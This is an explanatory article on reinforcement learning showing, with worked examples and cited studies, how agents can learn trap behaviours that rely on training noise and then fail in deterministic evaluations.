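# Reinforcement-learning policies that depend on training noise and fail in deterministic tests

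## What randomness is there in training, and what does a deterministic test remove?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The agent has to try different actions to learn, so nearly every method makes it act at random some of the time, and many environments add more randomness. Most agents still do well without the randomness, but some fail because what they learned only works with it.

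Suppose an agent in a small maze walks east along a corridor to a corner where the corridor turns north. Instead of turning, the agent keeps pushing east into the wall and stays where it is. Eventually one of its random actions is a step north, and from there it reaches the goal without trouble. If the same agent runs without random actions, it pushes east at the corner until the time limit. The corner is a trap, which is a state or loop of states that the agent never leaves when there is no noise.

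### The vocabulary, in one maze

A state is the situation the agent is in, here the cell it occupies. The actions are north, south, east and west. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes, for instance "at the end of the corridor, push east". A policy may also give each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in state s.

The reward is a number that follows each action. Say the maze pays 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, including a bump. One run from the start to the goal, or to the time limit, is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

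R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the goal is three moves from the end of the corridor (north, then east twice) and γ is 0.9. Counting from that cell, an agent that goes straight to the goal collects 0.9² = 0.81. If it reaches the goal only on its thirtieth move, it collects 0.9²⁹, or about 0.05. Discounting is therefore the reason that time at the wall lowers the return in training. Jensen (2023) points out in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* that tests usually leave out discounting. Without it, the quick agent and the slow one both score 1.

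The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. At the end of the corridor, V is 0.81 for a policy that walks straight to the goal and 0 for one that pushes east forever. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. For the first policy, Q is 0.81 for north and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for east, since pushing east only wastes one move. The action gap is the difference in Q between the best and second-best actions, here 0.081.

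The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value, usually written as an argmax over actions. With the correct values above, it goes north, but the agent at the wall has learned estimates in which east has the highest value.

### How four algorithms choose and learn

Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. During training it usually acts epsilon-greedily: with probability ε (epsilon) it takes a uniformly random action, and otherwise the action it rates best. The random draw can land on the best action too, so with |A| actions available

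π(a|s) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| for the best action, and ε/|A| for each of the others.

With four directions and ε = 0.1, the agent at the wall pushes east 92.5% of the time and steps north 2.5% of the time. After each step, which yields reward r and leads to state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate a little way (the learning rate α) towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

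The maximum over the next actions a′ corresponds to acting greedily from the next step on, although the agent will sometimes take a random action. Q-learning is therefore off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of a different policy from the one that gathers the data.

SARSA (for state, action, reward, state, action) replaces one term, the maximum, with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. It is on-policy, so its estimates include the effects of the agent's own noise, both harmful and helpful.

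In Jensen's simulations, an agent must cross a grid with a cliff along one edge. It receives −1 per step, −100 for walking off the cliff and +50 for reaching the goal. Q-learning and SARSA both trained with ε = 0.3, but only SARSA's values depend on that noise. Q-learning came to prefer the row right above the cliff, which is the shortest route for an agent that never takes a random step. SARSA came to prefer a route a safe distance away. People often set ε to 0 when they evaluate Q-learning agents, and the row by the cliff is then the best route, while SARSA's detour wastes steps.

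DQN, the deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. It stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, using targets from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. Like Q-learning, it is off-policy and usually gets its exploration noise from epsilon-greedy action selection.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) needs no epsilon because its policy is itself random. In games with a fixed list of actions, its network gives each action a score, and a function called a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The agent draws its action from those probabilities. Training raises the probability of actions that led to better returns than expected. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from what its current policy does.

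A policy run in this way is a sampled policy. A greedy policy can be derived from it by always taking the most probable action. Suppose that at the end of the corridor PPO has learned 40% for east, 35% for north and 25% for the rest. The sampled policy leaves the corner within a few steps, while the greedy policy chooses east every time and never gets out. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, makes the general point that sampling evaluates the trained policy, whereas argmax evaluates a deterministic policy derived from it, and that the two coincide only when the probabilities are sharply peaked. For agents that learn values, Keshari counts the greedy policy as the trained one. This is right for Q-learning and DQN but fits SARSA badly, because SARSA estimates the values of the noisy policy.

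Often it makes no difference whether a policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one (argmax). *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) compares the two on a factory problem in which the agent picks rules for ordering jobs on machines and is scored on the time until the last job is done. Sampling and argmax gave similar results. One reason offered is that after enough training a single action has nearly all the probability, so sampling almost always picks it. The other is that several of the rules lead to the same decision.

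Some agents combine both kinds of action noise. The agent in *StaQ* (2025) samples from a softmax policy and, in some environments, also takes a uniformly random action with probability 0.05 throughout learning.

### Noise in the agent and noise in the environment

Epsilon-greedy choice and sampling are both action noise, meaning randomness in the choice of action. A third form is noise added to continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) is an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions only. Its policy outputs one exact action, so the training code has to add the noise. *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a page of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, recommends Gaussian noise with mean zero for training and adds none at test time. Soft actor-critic, another method for continuous control, learns a distribution over actions and samples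 from it in training. At test time, OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic* page uses the mean action instead of a sample.

Transition noise is randomness in how the environment responds to an action. The environment's designer, or whoever sets its options, controls it. A standard small example is the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a grid of ice with holes in it. By default, the player moves in the chosen direction or in either of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. If the maze had the same ice for a floor, an agent that pushed east against the wall would slide north one time in three.

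Atari games needed transition noise from outside. The original console had no source of randomness, so the same actions always led to the same outcome, and a program could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, demonstrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute, which searches for a good sequence and replays it. Their remedy is sticky actions. At each frame the environment either carries out the agent's new choice or repeats what it carried out last. If aₜ is the action that the agent chooses at time t and Aₜ the action that the environment executes, then

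Aₜ = aₜ with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

The usual value of ς is 0.25, which was the highest value at which human players noticed no delay in the controls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. A new choice arrives k frames late with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς), so there is no delay 75% of the time and a one-frame delay about 19% of the time, and the average delay is a third of a frame. This noise cut the Brute's score on the game Asterix from 6,909 to 308, but DQN's only from 3,501 to 3,123. The Brute works well only when the noise is absent, which is the opposite weakness to that of the agent at the wall.

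The last source of randomness is the starting state. The environment or the evaluator may begin each episode differently, for example by idling for a random number of frames or by picking a position from a human's game. After that, the environment can be fully deterministic.

### What the test switches off

A typical deterministic test removes randomness from the agent's actions but not from the environment. *Evaluation Helper*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, describes a standard evaluation function that runs ten episodes and reports the average undiscounted return. The function runs with its "deterministic" setting on, which affects only the agent's actions.

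| Source of randomness | Who controls it | Does a typical deterministic test switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy actions | The person training the agent, through ε | Yes, ε becomes 0 |
| Sampling from learned probabilities | The learned policy | Yes, argmax replaces the draw |
| Gaussian noise on continuous actions | The training code (DDPG) or the learned policy (soft actor-critic) | Yes, the agent takes the exact or mean action |
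| Slippery transitions | The environment | No |
| Sticky actions | The environment | No |
| Random starts | The environment or the evaluator | No |

The first three rows have exceptions. Machado and colleagues note that published Atari evaluations often keep epsilon-greedy actions on, because they tend to score better than greedy ones. The name of a setting can also be misleading. Keshari warns that evaluation code labelled deterministic can still sample at every step. Conversely, in Stable-Baselines3, soft actor-critic agents trained with one type of exploration noise act deterministically at test time even when the user asks for random actions.

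Turning off action noise and turning off transition noise are therefore different tests, and an agent can pass the first and fail the second. Take the agent at the wall on the icy floor. With its action noise off it still reaches the goal, because the ice carries it north. Make the floor dry and keep a little epsilon, and it reaches the goal again. It stays in the corner only when both are off. So a good score in a "deterministic" test on slippery ground is no evidence that the policy can do without noise. (On slippery ground pushing at a wall may even be the right thing to do.)

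The kind of transition noise that remains also matters. Sticky actions do not help this agent, because it arrived by moving east and keeps choosing east, so any repeated action is also east. The same problem occurs in Atari. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* lists eight games that stay frozen until the player presses a button, among them Breakout, where the button is "fire". Until then the picture does not change and the episode never ends. A greedy policy whose preferred action on that picture is to do nothing will do nothing forever, at any level of stickiness, whereas an epsilon-greedy one will soon press "fire". If the environment instead replaced some of the agent's actions with uniformly random ones, an alternative that Machado and colleagues discuss, the effect would be the same as epsilon-greedy choice, and setting the agent to "deterministic" would not remove that noise.

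Atari defaults vary as well. The current software registers two families of environments. Those with names ending in "v5" use sticky actions with 25% probability, and those ending in "NoFrameskip-v4" don't use them. Two people who both report a deterministic test of the same game may therefore have removed different amounts of randomness.

With all sources of randomness turned off and a fixed starting state, every episode is identical. Ten episodes give no more information than one, and the lack of variation between them doesn't show how reliable the agent is.

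### Training curves and frozen checkpoints

Most people first see an agent's performance as a learning curve, which plots the average return of recent episodes during training. Those episodes are run with the noise on. The policy also changes over the course of them, so, as Keshari observes, the average doesn't describe any single version of the agent. One can instead save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's parameters at one moment, and test it without further learning, in separate episodes with the noise on and with it off. Any systematic difference then comes from the noise, since the parameters are the same. Comparing a training curve with a deterministic test mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of changes in the policy.

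On real hardware, a separate greedy evaluation can be essential. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart and found that only such an evaluation could tell stable policies from unstable ones. It then tested the selected candidates in five more runs from random starting positions, each lasting up to 4,800 steps, or four minutes.

Researchers disagree about which of the two numbers to report, and Machado and colleagues favour the average over the last training episodes. The training curve can understate or overstate how well an agent performs without noise, though people usually assume it understates it. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* calls the curve a good proxy that "underestimates the agent's true performance", and advises users of PPO to try deterministic actions because these often score better. That advice is sound for Jensen's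 cliff, where every random step risks a fall and a higher epsilon lowered the score. It is wrong for the agent at the wall, whose training curve includes every episode in which a random step came in time. The agent's frozen checkpoint scores 0 when tested without noise on a dry floor.

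## How can a stuck agent still score well during training?

With all noise off, the agent at the wall scores 0, yet during training it reaches the goal in almost every episode. A short calculation explains the difference and shows which training set-ups would reveal that the agent is stuck and which would hide it.

### The wait at the wall

At the corner only a random step north leads on. With four directions and ε = 0.1, the escape probability, meaning the chance per step that noise carries the agent out of the trap, is

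p = ε/4 = 0.025

(A random step west only sends the agent back a cell, and its next greedy step returns it to the corner. Such detours lengthen the average wait by about one step, and the arithmetic here ignores them.)

Every step is a new draw with the same odds. The agent leaves on exactly the k-th step if k − 1 draws fail and the next one succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p. The mean of this distribution is 1/p, so the agent waits 40 steps on average, and about half of the waits end within 28. If the episode allows N steps at the wall, the agent gets out with probability

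1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For N = 200 this is 99.4%, so only about one episode in 160 fails.

The delay does lower the discounted return. Let the cell north of the corner be worth 1. After one more step the agent is either in that cell, with probability p, or still in the corner, and γ shrinks the value of both outcomes:

V = γ[p + (1 − p)V], which gives V = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, V is about 0.71. An agent that turned north at once would get 0.99.

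| ε | Escape probability per step | Mean wait (steps) | Escapes within 200 steps | Discounted value, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 40 | 99.4% | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.0125 | 80 | 91.9% | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 400 | 39.4% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | Never leaves | 0% | 0 |

The first row looks like the record of a slightly slow agent and gives no reason to suspect that the agent is broken. If the learning curve plots undiscounted returns, even the slowness doesn't show, and the average return is 0.994. A window of 100 episodes has a 53% chance of containing no failures.

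The trap is easier to see if the reward includes a penalty for each step. In Jensen's cliff grid, where the penalty is 1 point per step, an agent would lose an average of 40 points per episode to a trap like this. That would look like a bad route, but it would still be far better than the −200 the same agent would score if it pushed at the wall until the time limit.

Random starts can make the trap even harder to notice. Suppose only one episode in ten passes the corner. The agent then gets stuck at the wall in about 0.06% of training episodes with ε = 0.1, and in 10% of test episodes without noise.

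Sampling actions from a policy can make a trap even harder to notice than epsilon-greedy does. The PPO agent from the last section had learned probabilities of 40% for east and 35% for north. Its escape probability is therefore 0.35 per step, and its mean wait is about three steps. The formula gives a value of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for leaving at once, and hardly anyone would notice that difference on a training curve. But the greedy policy derived from this agent always chooses east, so it never leaves the corner.

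### Several traps, and traps that need two steps

A maze may have several such corners in a row. At ε = 0.1, escaping each one takes 40 steps on average, so escaping three takes 120. The agent gets past n corners if at least n of its draws succeed in the time available. With 200 steps at the walls, it gets past two corners in 96.1% of episodes, three in 87.9% and five in 56.2%. The figure for three corners drops to 45.7% at ε = 0.05 and 1.4% at ε = 0.01.

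So extra traps lower the training score gradually, but they make no difference in a deterministic test (with the transition noise off too), because the first trap already stops the agent. An agent with a training success rate of 88% may be unable to get past any of the maze's three hard corners without noise, even though it appears to have nearly mastered the maze.

Some traps need two correct random steps in succession. Suppose the agent's greedy action in the cell north of the corner is to go back south. One lucky step is then useless unless a second follows immediately. If E is the expected number of steps from the corner,

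E = 1 + (1 − p)E + p[1 + (1 − p)E], which gives E = 1/p + 1/p²

At ε = 0.1 this is 40 + 1,600 = 1,640 steps, and the agent gets out within 200 steps in only 11.4% of episodes. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues point out in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that epsilon-greedy exploration has this problem in general, because its random actions are independent of one another and the next greedy action probably undoes most of them.

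A trap this deep is easy to notice because the agent also fails most of the time in training. The traps that go unnoticed until a deterministic test will mostly be shallow ones, which the agent can escape with a single random step. How shallow they must be depends on the time limit. If the agent has a small probability p of escaping at each step, its chance of escaping within N steps is roughly 1 − e^(−pN), so it depends on the product pN. With 10,000 steps instead of 200, the agent at ε = 0.1 would escape even the two-step trap in 99.8% of episodes.

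### Lowering epsilon on a schedule

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual practice of starting epsilon (ε) at a high value and reducing it during training. Under a 200-step limit, the chance of escape barely changes as ε falls from 1 to 0.1. It is still 91.9% at ε = 0.05, then drops to 63.3% at 0.02 and 39.4% at 0.01.

If ε falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, it reaches 0.05 only when 95% of the schedule is over. If an agent picked up the trap early, its score would stay healthy for nearly the whole run and drop suddenly at the end. Researchers could easily mistake that drop for forgetting or unstable learning, even though the agent's preference at the wall had not changed. Two-step traps show up sooner. Their mean wait is 20 steps at ε = 1, 1,640 at 0.1 and 160,400 at 0.01, so cutting ε to a tenth makes the wait about a hundred times longer, compared with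 ten times for the simple trap.

Many schedules stop lowering ε well above zero, so the drop in score never appears during training. With a floor of 0.1, the agent at the wall would keep scoring well however long it trained. In the forum thread *RLlib DQN Trainer Evaluate Function Help*, the user Sitting-Down describes training a DQN agent on a traffic simulation, with ε falling to a minimum of 0.2. Training seemed to work, but when the user evaluated the agent without exploration, it repeated one action throughout the simulation and scored very badly. A trap could produce this behaviour, but nobody in the thread established the cause, so the post is not evidence that a trap was to blame.

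Reducing ε also has a benefit that can mask the damage, which is that the agent makes fewer random mistakes elsewhere. Put a ledge before the corner, 20 steps long, where one of the four directions is fatal. The agent has to survive the ledge and then escape from the corner within 200 steps:

| ε | Survives the ledge | Escapes the corner | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 99.4% | 59.9% |
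| 0.05 | 77.8% | 91.9% | 71.5% |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 39.4% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate improves as ε falls from 0.1 to 0.05, as people hope it will. If the schedule ended there, the obvious conclusion would be that the agent does better with less noise and would do better still with none.

The trap can also stay hidden during testing if evaluators keep a small ε, as they often do for Atari. If the time limit is long, the occasional random actions are enough to get the agent out of a shallow trap.

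### Agents that do not press "fire"

Breakout is a real game with this kind of trap, because the ball does not launch until the player presses "fire". In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained improved versions of DQN on 61 Atari games and reported that in many of them, including Breakout, an agent can easily get stuck for a long time because it does not press the required key. Many games require the key again after every lost life. They do not consider this a bug, since a general agent ought to learn to start the game. Their observation is about training, and they did not test the agents with the noise removed.

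A stuck policy could still score well in training because random actions eventually free it. Breakout has four useful actions, one of which is "fire". If a policy never prefers "fire" while the ball is waiting, it launches the ball only by a random action, with probability ε/4 per decision, as in the formula for the corner. With ε = 0.01, the average wait is 400 decisions, or about 27 seconds, since a decision usually lasts four frames and the game runs at 60 frames per second. Waiting to launch five balls takes a little over two minutes on average, out of the 30 that many papers allow per episode, and loses no points. Such a policy could therefore have an excellent training average but score exactly 0 when ε is 0.

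The waiting does hinder learning. Toromanoff and colleagues observe that the replay memory, the store of past steps that the network trains on, fills up with useless steps. In the maze, if the wait takes 40 steps and the rest of the route takes 20, the agent spends two thirds of its steps pushing at a wall.

Even without noise, training software can rescue an agent that would otherwise get stuck. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* describes two standard additions to the games. One takes the starting action after every reset, for games that stay fixed until the player fires. The other treats a lost life as the end of an episode during training. With both in place, the software launches every ball, so the agent never has to. The documentation suggests turning off the lost-life rule for testing to avoid confusing resets. Presumably, the software then launches only the first ball, and an agent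 that never learned to fire gets stuck after losing it. This is worth checking before blaming missing noise for a motionless Breakout agent. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025), in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds*, found that PPO agents averaged 153.8 in Breakout with argmax and 242.0 with mild sampling, but did not identify the cause.

*Mastering the Game of Sungka from Random Play* (Dionido and Bautista, 2019) describes a clearer case of dependence on ε. Dionido and Bautista trained a DQN agent on a Filipino board game in which each player picks one of seven "houses" and distributes the stones in it. Training was faster and more stable when they kept ε at 0.05 throughout than when they lowered it from 0.9 to 0.05. At test time they first set ε to 0, and when the model had not trained well enough, it got stuck choosing a house with no stones. Presumably the board did not change after such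 a choice, so the greedy choice did not change either.

They responded by testing with a small ε instead of zero, using 0.01 for their main results. With that setting, the agent won 99.4% of 1,000 games against a random opponent when moving first. They give no matching figure for ε = 0, so how many of those wins needed a random move is unknown. They saw the problem only in insufficiently trained models, so the final agent may not have had it.

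### What else a training curve averages

Machado and colleagues averaged scores over the last 100 training episodes, Toromanoff and colleagues recommend the same number, and Keshari also found running means in code for the ProcGen games. The policy keeps changing during those episodes. In the experiments of Schaul and colleagues, a DQN-type agent updated its network once every 16 frames. At that rate, 100 two-minute episodes contain 45,000 updates. The running mean therefore combines scores from tens of thousands of slightly different policies, and it can be high even if none of them would score well when frozen.

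Researchers also often average scores over several training runs. If the agent is stuck at the wall in one run out of five, with ε = 0.1, the mean training score falls from 1 to 0.999. A deterministic test of the five final policies would give a mean of 0.8.

Time limits also cap how much reward an agent can lose in a trap. *Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes PPO agents that kept choosing the same invalid move, even though they received a negative reward each time. Randomness and extra exploration did not stop them. Resetting the game after a fixed number of steps did, for all but one of the models that used it, and they trained for longer and learned more. But the reset also prevented a repeated move from adding up to a large loss, which makes loops harder to detect from the learning curve. According to the paper, it also makes the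 curves of agents trained with and without resets hard to compare.

### Policy churn

The changing weights may also help the agent escape traps. An update to a neural network changes its output for many states, including states that were not in the batch used for the update. This sometimes changes which action has the highest value. Schaul and colleagues call this turnover of greedy actions policy churn and have measured how fast it happens.

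They compared each network with its version from one update earlier, on states from the replay memory, and counted the states where the greedy action differed. They did this in 15 Atari games with two agents: DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. A single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Over the roughly ten million updates of a full training run, this adds up to about a million changes per state. Even in games such as Pong, where the score had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions.

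Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the greedy policy to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured number is about one.

Their next experiment asked whether churn can replace random actions. They trained DoubleDQN in four ways:

| Epsilon after the early phase | Network that chooses the actions | Result |
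|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Current one | The baseline |
| 0 | Current one | Good performance in many games |
| 0.01 | Copy refreshed every 120,000 frames | Sometimes worse than the baseline |
| 0 | Copy refreshed every 120,000 frames | Collapse in most games |

The "early phase" is the first 2% of training, when ε decayed as usual in all four versions, so even the runs with ε = 0 began with many random actions. R2D2 had no such phase, and it did worse with ε = 0 in about half of the games. Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn is a significant source of exploration and that ε matters less than people thought. They add that a positive ε still helps an agent get unstuck in some settings.

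In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, Tang and Berseth (2024) argue that churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy feed each other and bias learning, both in DQN and in policy-based methods such as PPO. They added a term to the training objective that discourages changes in the network's output on states outside the current batch. This reduced churn and improved either learning speed or final score in a range of environments. Their result is compatible with churn helping exploration, because Schaul and colleagues found that refreshing the acting network only about once per 1,000 updates keeps most of that benefit, so DQN has far more churn than exploration requires.

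Neither result shows what happens to a trained agent in a deterministic test. Schaul and colleagues did not compare frozen policies with and without noise. The closest test was the last version in the table, where the acting network stayed fixed for 120,000 frames, or 33 minutes of play, at ε = 0. But the network then received new weights, the scores came from training, and the collapse may reflect poor training data more than agents stuck in traps. In another experiment, they used a snapshot of a good policy to supply a learner with steady data and found that churn persisted.

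Still, we can reasonably infer that freezing the weights removes another way to escape. At a churn rate of 10% per update, the greedy action in an average state lasts about ten updates, or 160 frames. At four frames per decision, that is 40 decisions, the same as the mean wait at the wall with ε = 0.1. An agent that pushes east now may therefore switch to north a few seconds later without any random action, because an update for other states shifted its estimates.

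The estimate is rough and probably too optimistic for real traps. The new greedy action could also be south or west, and if all three alternatives are equally likely, the wait for north is about 120 decisions. Churn may also be slower than average in the corner. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to switch mainly between actions of nearly equal estimated value, and churn fell substantially when they used a learning rule that widens the action gap. An agent whose estimates put east far ahead of north would keep pushing east for much longer.

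If the inference is right, the end of the learning curve is not equivalent to a deterministic test even when ε falls to 0. A forum question, *Evaluation reward lower than training when exploration is zero*, describes a gap of this kind. The user trained with Ape-X, a distributed form of DQN, and reduced ε from 0.2 to 0 by step 600,000. The environment had no randomness and was the same in training and evaluation, so the user expected the two curves to meet, but the evaluation score stayed below the training score. Churn could produce such a gap, but so could a configuration mistake, and the cause is not clear from the post.

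## When is pushing against a wall the best policy?

Pushing against the wall is the better choice on the ice of Frozen Lake, where only one move in three goes the chosen way. An agent that pushes east slides north one time in three and otherwise stays where it is, so it takes three steps on average to move north past the corner. An agent that tries to go north also succeeds one time in three, but it slides back west along the corridor just as often and has to return, which raises its average to six steps. On a dry floor, pushing east would be a mistake, because a single step north would take the agent past the corner.

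A policy that fails without noise can therefore be the best one for the noisy environment. Switching off the noise changes the task, so the failure doesn't show that training went wrong.

### A cell with a hole beside it

Pushing against a wall is more advantageous when the alternative is dangerous. For example, suppose a cell has the goal to the north, a hole to the east, and walls to the west and south. Each action moves the agent in the chosen direction with probability 1 − 2q and slips to each side with probability q.

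An agent that pushes west slips north into the goal with probability q. Otherwise it hits one of the two walls and stays in place, and it can never slip east. Its chance of still being in the cell after N steps is (1 − q)ᴺ. For any q above 0, this approaches 0 as N grows, so the agent is certain to reach the goal eventually, and it takes 1/q steps on average.

An agent that heads north reaches the goal with probability 1 − 2q, falls into the hole with probability q, and bumps into the west wall with probability q. The bumps only delay the outcome, so its overall chance of success is

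(1 − 2q) / (1 − 2q + q) = (1 − 2q) / (1 − q)

At q = 1/3, this is 1/2. At q = 0, the agent that heads north always succeeds and the one that pushes west never arrives.

With unlimited time and no discounting, pushing west is best for every q above 0, even at q = 0.001, where the agent waits 1,000 steps to avoid a risk of 0.1%. Discounting makes the wait costly. If entering the goal pays 1, the two values are

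V(west) = q / (1 − γ(1 − q)) and V(north) = (1 − 2q) / (1 − γq)

| q | Mean wait when pushing west (steps) | Success rate when heading north | V(west), γ = 0.99 | V(north), γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never arrives | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 94.7% | 0.840 | 0.947 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 91.3% | 0.897 | 0.912 |
| 0.09 | 11.1 | 90.1% | 0.908 | 0.900 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 88.9% | 0.917 | 0.888 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 50% | 0.980 | 0.498 |

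At γ = 0.99, the best action changes at a q of about 0.086. This figure comes from setting the two values equal, which gives γq² + 3(1 − γ)q − (1 − γ) = 0. The same equation gives 0.206 for γ = 0.9 and 0.030 for γ = 0.999. Waiting lowers the value by roughly (1 − γ)/q and the hole lowers it by roughly q, so the change comes somewhere near the square root of 1 − γ. A time limit has an effect similar to discounting. With 200 steps and no discounting, pushing west becomes the better choice at a q of about 0.02.

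Suppose we train two agents in this cell with q = 0.05, one using γ = 0.99 and the other γ = 0.999. If each learns the optimal policy for its γ, the first heads north and the second pushes west. With slipping switched off, the first reaches the goal in one step and the second scores 0.

### Two familiar grids

The best-known grid of this kind is the 4×3 world in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to the online notes *MDP*, a move has its intended outcome with probability 0.8 and goes off at right angles with probability 0.2, and an agent that hits a wall does not move. In the terms used above, q is 0.1. One square in the rightmost column gives a reward of +1, the square below it gives −1, and both end the episode. A block fills one square in the middle of the grid. The cell between the block and the losing square is much like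 the one described earlier, with a wall to the west, a loss to the east and the way to the goal to the north, except that its south side is open.

The best policy depends on the cost of a step. At the usual cost of 0.04, an agent in the bottom row takes the long way round to avoid passing the losing square. If it is right beside that square, it heads north and accepts the risk. When the cost falls below about 0.027, solving the equations for the grid shows that the best action there is instead to push west into the block. The agent then stays put 80% of the time and slides north or south the rest. It needs 11.3 steps on average to reach the goal and never falls into the losing square. In the corner directly below the losing square, the best action is to push south into the outer wall once a step costs less than about 0.022.

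A deterministic test from the usual start, in the bottom left corner, would not show that the most cautious policy depends on noise. With the slipping off, the policy goes up the left side and along the top to the goal in five moves, without entering either of the two cells where it would get stuck. Only a test that starts episodes in those cells would reveal the problem.

Frozen Lake gives a starker result. Its standard small map has 16 cells, with the start in one corner, the goal in the opposite one and four holes between them. On slippery ice with γ = 0.99, the best policy pushes against the edge of the map in six of the eleven cells where the agent has a choice to make. One of the six is the start. The environment also has a non-slippery setting, in which this policy never leaves the start. The opposite policy takes the shortest route from every cell, going down where two routes are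 equally short:

| Policy | Reaches the goal on slippery ice | Reaches the goal on non-slippery ice |
|---|---|---|
| Best for slippery ice (γ = 0.99) | 82.4% | 0% |
| Shortest route from every cell | 4.5% | 100% |

These figures follow from the map and the slip rule, assuming no time limit. Each policy is right for its own environment and nearly useless in the other. Even an agent trained perfectly on slippery ice would score 0 in a test without slipping.

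### Treating exploration as part of the environment

The slips belong to the environment, while the agent at the wall in the maze relied on its own random actions. Mathematically these can be the same thing. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Monte Carlo Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, construct a new environment with the exploration "moved inside". With probability 1 − ε, the new environment responds to the agent's action as before. With probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random and responds to that one. If P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, the new probabilities are

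P_ε(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) P(s′|s, a) + (ε/|A|) Σ_b P(s′|s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Any policy that gives every action a probability of at least ε/|A| is called ε-soft. The best an agent can do in the new environment with any policy equals the best it can do in the old one with an ε-soft policy. Sutton and Barto use this to prove that repeatedly making a policy ε-greedy with respect to its own values, if these are computed exactly, improves it until it is the best of the ε-soft policies.

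An agent that has to keep exploring therefore faces the same kind of problem as a player on ice, and its best policy may differ from the best one without exploration. Pushing against a wall isn't necessarily sensible for an epsilon-greedy agent, though. Suppose the agent is on dry ground with ε = 0.1, in the cell with the hole to its east. If it keeps pushing west into the wall, each step has a 2.5% chance of taking it north and a 2.5% chance of taking it east into the hole, so it succeeds half the time. If it heads north, it succeeds 97.4% of the time.

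On ice, the agent's chosen direction determines where it can slip, and pushing west keeps it from slipping into the hole. But epsilon-greedy exploration draws from the same four actions whatever the agent prefers, so an agent that needs to move north does better to choose north than to wait for a random step.

This holds beyond the one cell. Suppose the environment has no transition noise, the agent observes the full state, γ is below 1, and bumping into a wall pays nothing. Let V be the value of a state under the best ε-soft policy, and suppose that pushing at the wall is the best action there. Its value is γV, since the agent ends up where it was. No other action has a higher value. V is a weighted average of the action values, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

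V ≤ γV

That is impossible if V is positive. The same argument excludes a loop of several states without reward, if we apply it to the state in the loop with the highest value. Under these conditions, a trap that the agent escapes only through epsilon-greedy exploration is always a mistake, provided that the trap's value is above 0. The maze corner, worth 0.71 at ε = 0.1, is a trap of this kind. (Why training fails to correct such mistakes is a separate matter.)

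The condition that the agent observes the full state is essential. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017), which presents small test environments for safety problems, describes an agent that learned to push at a wall for a good reason. The agent has to choose between two boxes, only one of which holds a reward. In one room, a "foe" uses the agent's past choices to estimate which box it is less likely to pick, and puts the reward there. The agent cannot see the foe's records, so its best defence is to be unpredictable.

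The agent was Rainbow, a version of DQN with several improvements, whose only randomness came from ε. It learned to move up into the wall until a random action took it left or right. This worked reasonably well at first but poorly as ε approached 0.01. If one sideways step is enough, the mean wait is 2/ε steps, or 20 at ε = 0.1 and 200 at ε = 0.01. A2C, an on-policy algorithm that samples its actions from learned probabilities, solved all the rooms almost optimally.

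### Cliff walking

Exploration can change the best policy without creating a trap. The standard example is cliff walking, where Q-learning learns the route along the edge and SARSA learns a safer detour, as in Jensen's simulations. In the original version, from the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook, ε is fixed at 0.1 and a fall sends the agent back to the start.

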